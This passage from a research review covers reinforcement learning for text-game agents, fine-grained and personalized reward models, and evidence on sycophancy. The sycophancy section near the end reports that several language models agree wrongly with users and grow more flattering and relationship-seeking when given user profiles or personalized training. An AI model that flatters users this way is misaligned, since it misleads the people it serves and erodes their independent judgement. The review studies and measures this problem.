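For agents, the comparison began with a result that seemed to strongly favour RL. Wang, Jansen and colleagues, including Ammanabrolu, built *ScienceWorld* (2022), a text simulation of 30 primary-school science tasks. In one task, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity by wiring it into a circuit with a battery and a bulb. An RL agent with 1.5 million parameters averaged 0.17 out of 1, while two imitation models with 11 billion parameters each averaged 0.08 after training on more than 200,000 recorded steps.

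Wang and colleagues concluded that interactive training made better use of data and parameters. But none of the agents performed well. On the task of finding a non-living thing, the RL agent scored 0.56, lower than the 0.63 scored by choosing valid actions at random. The imitation models also received only a short history, mainly the last action and the observations around it.

*SwiftSage* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which Ammanabrolu also coauthored, showed how much that history mattered. Its Swift module, an imitation model with 770 million parameters, took the last ten actions as input and was trained on a more balanced set of examples. It scored 49.2 out of 100 by itself, while the RL agent scored 15.6 in the same comparison. So most of RL's apparent advantage in ScienceWorld came from comparing it with weak imitation models.

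Swift's demonstrations contained only correct actions, so it had no examples of how to recover from a mistake, a weakness that advocates of RL would expect. It might keep trying to turn on a broken stove, for example. The full SwiftSage system called on GPT-4 to make a new plan whenever Swift got stuck, chose an invalid action, met something unexpected or had to make a critical decision, which raised the score to 84.7. No part of the system used RL in ScienceWorld, although OpenAI had used RLHF to train GPT-4. SwiftSage also had access to the game's score as it played, which few real tasks would provide, and this helped it detect when it was stuck.

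Researchers still test agents on ScienceWorld. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates them on 24 of the benchmark's task types.

### Training larger agents

Wang and Ammanabrolu returned to the question with language models that had to write their own commands without a list of valid ones. They used TextWorld, which generates text games of a chosen size. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters won 17 per cent of games with two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution. After PPO training with 5,000 practice games per epoch, it won 88 per cent. In games with eight rooms and twelve objects, its win rate rose from 3 to 51 per cent.

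Some of this learning transferred to larger games. A model trained only on the smallest games won 27 per cent of those with eight rooms and twelve objects. A model trained on games with eight rooms but only three objects won 51 per cent, as many as the model trained on the larger games. Transfer to longer solutions was weaker. On games with an eight-step solution, four rooms and six objects, the model trained on the smallest games won 12 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for a model trained on those eight-step games.

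They then asked how to divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and RL, assuming one demonstration uses as much of it as ten RL games. Each model trained on the smallest games, then played those and the games with eight-step solutions. The top row is outside the budget and is included for comparison.

| Demonstrations | RL games | Wins, smallest games (%) | Wins, eight-step games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
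| 0 | 5,000 | 88 | 12 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 54 | 11 |
| 20 | 800 | 62 | 15 |
| 40 | 600 | 72 | 44 |
| 60 | 400 | 85 | 59 |
| 80 | 200 | 95 | 35 |
| 100 | 0 | 95 | 55 |

Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend 60 demonstrations followed by 400 RL games, and describe RL as essential for generalization. The table doesn't really show that it is. Demonstrations alone scored ten points higher on the smallest games and only four points lower on the harder ones. With 100 test games, a four-point difference could easily be chance. The drop from 59 to 35 per cent between neighbouring rows also suggests a lot of noise. The model with no demonstrations generalized worst. The results do support starting with demonstrations, but they have to come from the right domain. When the model first learned from a different set of games, later RL training collapsed.

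The choice of algorithm also made a large difference. PPO trains a critic, as KG-A2C did, whereas RLOO and GRPO compare several attempts at the same task. On the smallest games, the small model started at 15 per cent and reached 88 per cent with PPO, 51 with RLOO and 18 with GRPO. On the harder games, a 7-billion-parameter model started at 28 per cent and reached 72, 47 and 36 per cent respectively. Wang and Ammanabrolu take RLOO's gains as evidence that their general set-up works without PPO's particular shortcuts. That seems fair, but the size of PPO's lead is less certain, because they report searching for good settings only for PPO.

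They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix real software, using GRPO because it needed less compute there. The model's success rate rose from 4 to 22 per cent when the reward was the share of tests passed. When the reward required every test to pass, the rate stayed at about 4 per cent, presumably because the model almost never received a reward.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

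In June 2025, Ammanabrolu gave an online talk at Cambridge, *Interactive and Grounded Learning*, partly about RL agents that learn world models, which they use to work out what to do next and why. Researchers dispute whether RL can teach a language model anything so new. Some argue that it only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. The formula behind DPO gives this argument some theoretical support, since the best policy under a KL penalty is a reweighted version of the original model. Any text with zero probability under the original model therefore keeps zero probability. But language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so the formula alone does not show how far RL can go in practice.

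Yang Yue and colleagues tested the idea in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. With one attempt, RL-trained models beat the base models they came from, but with hundreds of attempts, the base models solved more problems. RL seemed to have made good solutions more frequent but lost some rare ones. Rulin Shao and colleagues then found that even random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. The effect was mostly absent in other model families. This result resembles Choshen's with a constant reward, and suggests that some of the improvement came from behavior the Qwen model already had.

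There is also good evidence that RL can add abilities. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer, on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented operations on strings of text, which could not have been in the model's earlier training data. They taught it the single operations from examples, then used RL to teach it to combine two. The model then solved problems that combined more than two, but further supervised training on the same kind of problem did not produce this ability.

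These results are compatible if RL can build new skills from ones the model already has, given long enough training and suitable tasks. The sharpening argument still fairly describes many shorter training runs, but sharpening can be a large practical gain. An agent usually gets one attempt at a task, so it matters whether a solution appears once in a hundred attempts or most of the time.

Wang and Ammanabrolu's results do not settle the question, because they do not report how well their base models do when given many attempts. If a model had a 3 per cent chance of winning each game, it would win a given game at least once in 100 attempts about 95 per cent of the time, so even the rise from 3 to 51 per cent could be sharpening. Their results on ALFWorld, a simulator of household tasks, are more informative. The base model never succeeded there, and they gave it 300 demonstrations before starting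 RL.

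## Detailed and personal feedback in place of one average preference

RL can only improve what the reward measures. In ordinary RLHF, the reward is one number for a whole answer, based on many people's choices. In several papers from 2022 and 2023, Ammanabrolu and his coauthors argued that this number leaves out too much. It doesn't show which sentence was wrong, and it averages away disagreements, so people who want two lines get the same compromise as people who want two pages. The evidence for more detailed feedback is fairly good, although it comes from small, old models. The case for personal feedback is weaker. Adapting a model to each person added little in tests with real users, and personalization can also make models more flattering.

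### More than one number per answer

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) keeps the single score but uses it to teach the model what both good and bad texts look like. The goal was to stop GPT-2 from producing toxic text. The model first writes continuations of 85,000 prompts, and Perspective, a Google service that rates how rude a comment is, scores each one. Quark sorts the texts by score into five equal bands and gives each band a label. The model then trains on texts from all five bands, with the label in front of each text, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model. Next it writes new texts under the best label, which join the pool for another round of sorting and training. The finished model always writes under the best label.

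For each test prompt, the researchers generated 25 continuations. The original model produced at least one toxic text for 52 per cent of prompts, compared with 4.4 per cent for a model trained with PPO and 3.5 per cent for Quark. Quark's text was also slightly more fluent than PPO's. But Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, so the human ratings matter more. The paper reports that raters found Quark less toxic than every alternative. On the main set of prompts, however, its table shows Quark and PPO tied, with raters judging each less toxic than the other in 12 per cent of comparisons.

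The bad examples were useful. When the model trained only on the best band, toxicity fell further, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the wording became much more repetitive.

A year later, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, split up the score itself. Crowdworkers read a model's answers to factual questions and marked the exact words that were irrelevant or repetitive, the words that were false or unverifiable, and any important information that was missing. The researchers trained a reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model scores each clause, the factuality model each sentence, and the completeness model the whole answer. PPO then uses a combined reward for each token:

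reward at token t = Σ (w_k × R_k) − β × KL

The sum includes each reward model k that scores a clause, sentence or whole answer ending at that token. R_k is that model's score, w_k is its weight, and the last term is the usual KL penalty. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

Suppose somebody asks whether water boils more quickly at high altitudes. The model first writes that water takes longer to boil there, which is false, and then that it boils at a lower temperature there, which is true. Both sentences are relevant, so each gets 0.3. The false one loses 0.5, for a total of −0.2. The true one gains 0.5, plus another 0.3 if the completeness score is 1, for a total of 1.1. In ordinary RLHF, the model would get a single number after the last word, perhaps −0.35, which would penalize the true sentence along with the false one.

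Wu and colleagues first tried this on toxicity. Scoring each sentence as the model wrote it lowered average toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for one score at the end and 0.192 for GPT-2 without either kind of training. On the factual questions, raters compared 200 of the new method's answers with those from ordinary RLHF. They judged the new method's answers more complete in 39 cases and less complete in 19. They rated its overall quality better in 61 cases and worse in 49, with 90 ties, a difference small enough to be chance.

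The accuracy of the reward models helps explain the gains. Given two answers, the completeness model picked the one that people had judged more complete 70.9 per cent of the time. The model trained on overall preferences picked the preferred answer only 57.2 per cent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. This supports the claim that overall judgements of long answers are hard to learn from. It also means ordinary RLHF used a very poor reward model, and a better one might have closed much of the gap.

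In this study, marking errors took about six minutes per question, about the same as comparing whole answers, while writing a good answer took about 15. But somebody has to decide which errors matter for each new task, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the public would give messier feedback than the workers they had carefully instructed.

The reward models also conflict with each other. Without the relevance model, answers became 76 per cent longer because the policy copied from its source passages. Without the factuality model, the policy answered more directly but made things up. Wu and colleagues treat this partly as an advantage, because a developer can change the weights to suit different users. That seems at least partly right, since a single score has to balance the same goals in a way nobody can see or adjust.

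### Fitting a model to each user

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, dealt with preferences that conflict outright. They used three pairs: simple or expert language, short or thorough answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. A user picks one from each pair, which gives eight combinations. They trained a separate policy with PPO for each of the six preferences, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. To serve a user, they average the three relevant policies:

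user's policy = w₁ × policy₁ + w₂ × policy₂ + w₃ × policy₃

The weights add up to 1, and the averaging applies to every number inside the networks. If one connection has a strength of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the three policies, equal weights give 0.5. The result isn't guaranteed to combine the three behaviours, but in practice it often does, probably because the policies started from the same point and haven't moved far from it.

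Training one policy per preference takes fewer runs than training one model for each combination of preferences. With n pairs of preferences, it takes 2n runs instead of 2ⁿ. The difference is small for three pairs (six runs against eight) but large for ten (20 against 1,024). When Jang and colleagues added a fourth pair, a sassy and a sarcastic tone, the number of combinations doubled to 16, but they only had to train two more policies.

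The main method they compare against, Prompted-MORL, trains a single model with the user's preferences written into the prompt. It needs only one training run, but that run has to cover the combinations of preferences, and they had to repeat it when they added the new tones. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five, judged first by GPT-4 and then by people.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge (%) | People as judges (%) |
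|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0 | 42.4 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| Preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.7 | 44.7 |
| Supervised training on preferred answers | 53.0 | 52.2 |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| Personalized Soups | 55.2 | 55.3 |

GPT-4 ranked Personalized Soups first, while human judges preferred Prompted-MORL. In direct comparisons with Prompted-MORL, Personalized Soups won 53 per cent of the time when GPT-4 judged and 44 per cent when people did. The human result deserves more weight because GPT-4 had also supplied the preferences for training. Ordinary RLHF did badly because the test measured how well answers fitted a particular set of preferences. It came first when GPT-4 judged which answers were more helpful in general.

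Both RL methods need access to the model's weights, which companies often keep private. In Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, the large model stays frozen and a small one, the adapter, adjusts its choice of each token:

P(token) = P_large(token) × P_adapter(token) ÷ Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the large model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6 and "person" 0.4, while the adapter gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, and dividing by their sum, Z = 0.42, gives "idiot" 0.14 and "person" 0.86. RL rewards the text that the two models produce together but changes only the adapter. Running GPT-3 throughout training would have cost too much, so a smaller model was used in its place.

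An adapter trained with GPT-2 and then attached to GPT-3 cut the chance that at least one of 25 texts would be toxic from 19.7 to 5.6 per cent. Training the adapter with a model that had learned to imitate GPT-3 cut it to 2.8 per cent. On a task that required writing a sentence with given words in a given order, the adapter raised GPT-3's success rate from 37 to 88.5 per cent. Quark, PPO and NLPO all trained adapters about equally well.

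A company could in principle keep one adapter for each customer, though Lu and colleagues trained theirs for tasks rather than people. The method requires the large model's token probabilities, which were unavailable for GPT-4. GPT-4 also got the word order right 84.8 per cent of the time from instructions alone, so better models were already reducing the need for an adapter.

### Real users and simulated ones

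In Personalized Soups, the 24 human judges rated answers against preferences the researchers had assigned to them rather than their own. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), including Ammanabrolu, point out in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that real users also give very little feedback each. They suggest pooling feedback from people with similar tastes.

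The best test so far suggests that most of the benefit comes from pooling people's ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people in 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, and the second had a description of the user in its prompt. The third was trained with DPO on the whole group's earlier ratings. The fourth was trained on the same ratings but also had a small set of trained numbers for each user.

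People preferred the two models trained on the ratings to the other two, but the personal version was only marginally better than the pooled one. Feedback from a varied group therefore helped, but knowing who gave it added little. This result is closer to Ammanabrolu's work at Databricks, which UC San Diego describes as learning from "large populations of people", than to Personalized Soups. Personalization could still bring larger gains, since the ratings were two years old and the models had only 8 billion parameters. Pooled training may also personalize indirectly, because people with different tastes tend to ask different questions.

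Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the right order but predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own repeated judgements did. That is a serious problem for research on personalization, which depends on individual judgements. Reward models have a similar weakness. On *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a human-annotated benchmark, leading reward models did well on general questions but worse on questions that depended on the user.

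### Flattery and echo chambers

A model that learns what a person likes may learn to agree with them. Kirk and colleagues found that both their trained models had become more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded this in short conversations, but it may not be good for them over months.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested how user profiles affect 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages containing claims that a good assistant should often question, and counted how often each model agreed when it shouldn't have. Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised this rate by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the longer prompt alone didn't explain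 the increase.

These users were synthetic, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, got similar results with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. They tested whether a model giving advice on a personal dispute would find any fault with the person asking. Memory profiles increased excessive agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The differences between models suggest that excessive agreement is avoidable.

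Average preferences don't seem to be the main cause of flattery either. In the three sets of human ratings that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, people favoured the more agreeable answer by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, often because the user was right. When the user made a mistaken moral claim, however, visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters from five countries in the Community Alignment dataset slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

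Splitting the reward into separate qualities doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness, and the supportiveness guide rewarded answers that validated the user's views. They trained a small model on guides that promoted each of 20 values and on guides that promoted its opposite. Wrongful agreement averaged 39.9 per cent with the guides that promoted the values and 36.9 per cent with the guides that promoted their opposites. They had picked values likely to cause this problem, so the result shows that it can happen but is little evidence of how common it is.

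*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that if every assistant leans towards its user's opinions, each user could end up alone in an echo chamber. A common reply is to personalize the assistant's manner but not its content. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) describes the ideal as adapting tone and rapport while keeping the model's accuracy independent of what the user believes.

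When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, answers became about a quarter shorter, but the share of sentences that passed their factuality model also fell, from 81.6 to 76 per cent. A user who asked only for brevity would also have got less accurate answers.

### Common standards

Few people in this debate want users to decide everything. Xie and colleagues accept that people share some preferences, such as for a friendly and helpful tone. The dispute is over how much to fix for everyone and who should decide. With separate reward models, a developer could hold the weight on factuality constant and let users change the rest. Averaging policies, as in Personalized Soups, offers no obvious way to set such a limit. People also disagree about common standards, as the crowdworkers who checked GALAD's moral labels did.

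Personalization also leaves out part of what people want from a model that respects disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three aims in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, using the example of whether a city should have more car-free streets. A model could set out the range of views (Overton pluralism). It could argue faithfully from one requested perspective, such as that of people with limited mobility (steerable pluralism). Or it could give each answer as often as the population does (distributional pluralism). An assistant that tells each resident what they already think might satisfy all of them without achieving any of these aims.

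Most research has pursued the second and third aims. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that tested a model against the views of an identifiable group of people. Only four tested whether the model covered the range of views, and none of those four did so for a particular country or subgroup. A model can also match an average while making large mistakes. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, equally large group favour a policy, a model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall 50 per cent right.

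Researchers are now gathering preferences from more places. *PLURAL* (2026) is a large dataset of synthetic preferences representing values from many countries. Human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan found that models trained on it represented their national values better than the baseline models did. But even an accurate national average would hide the many disagreements among people within a country such as India.
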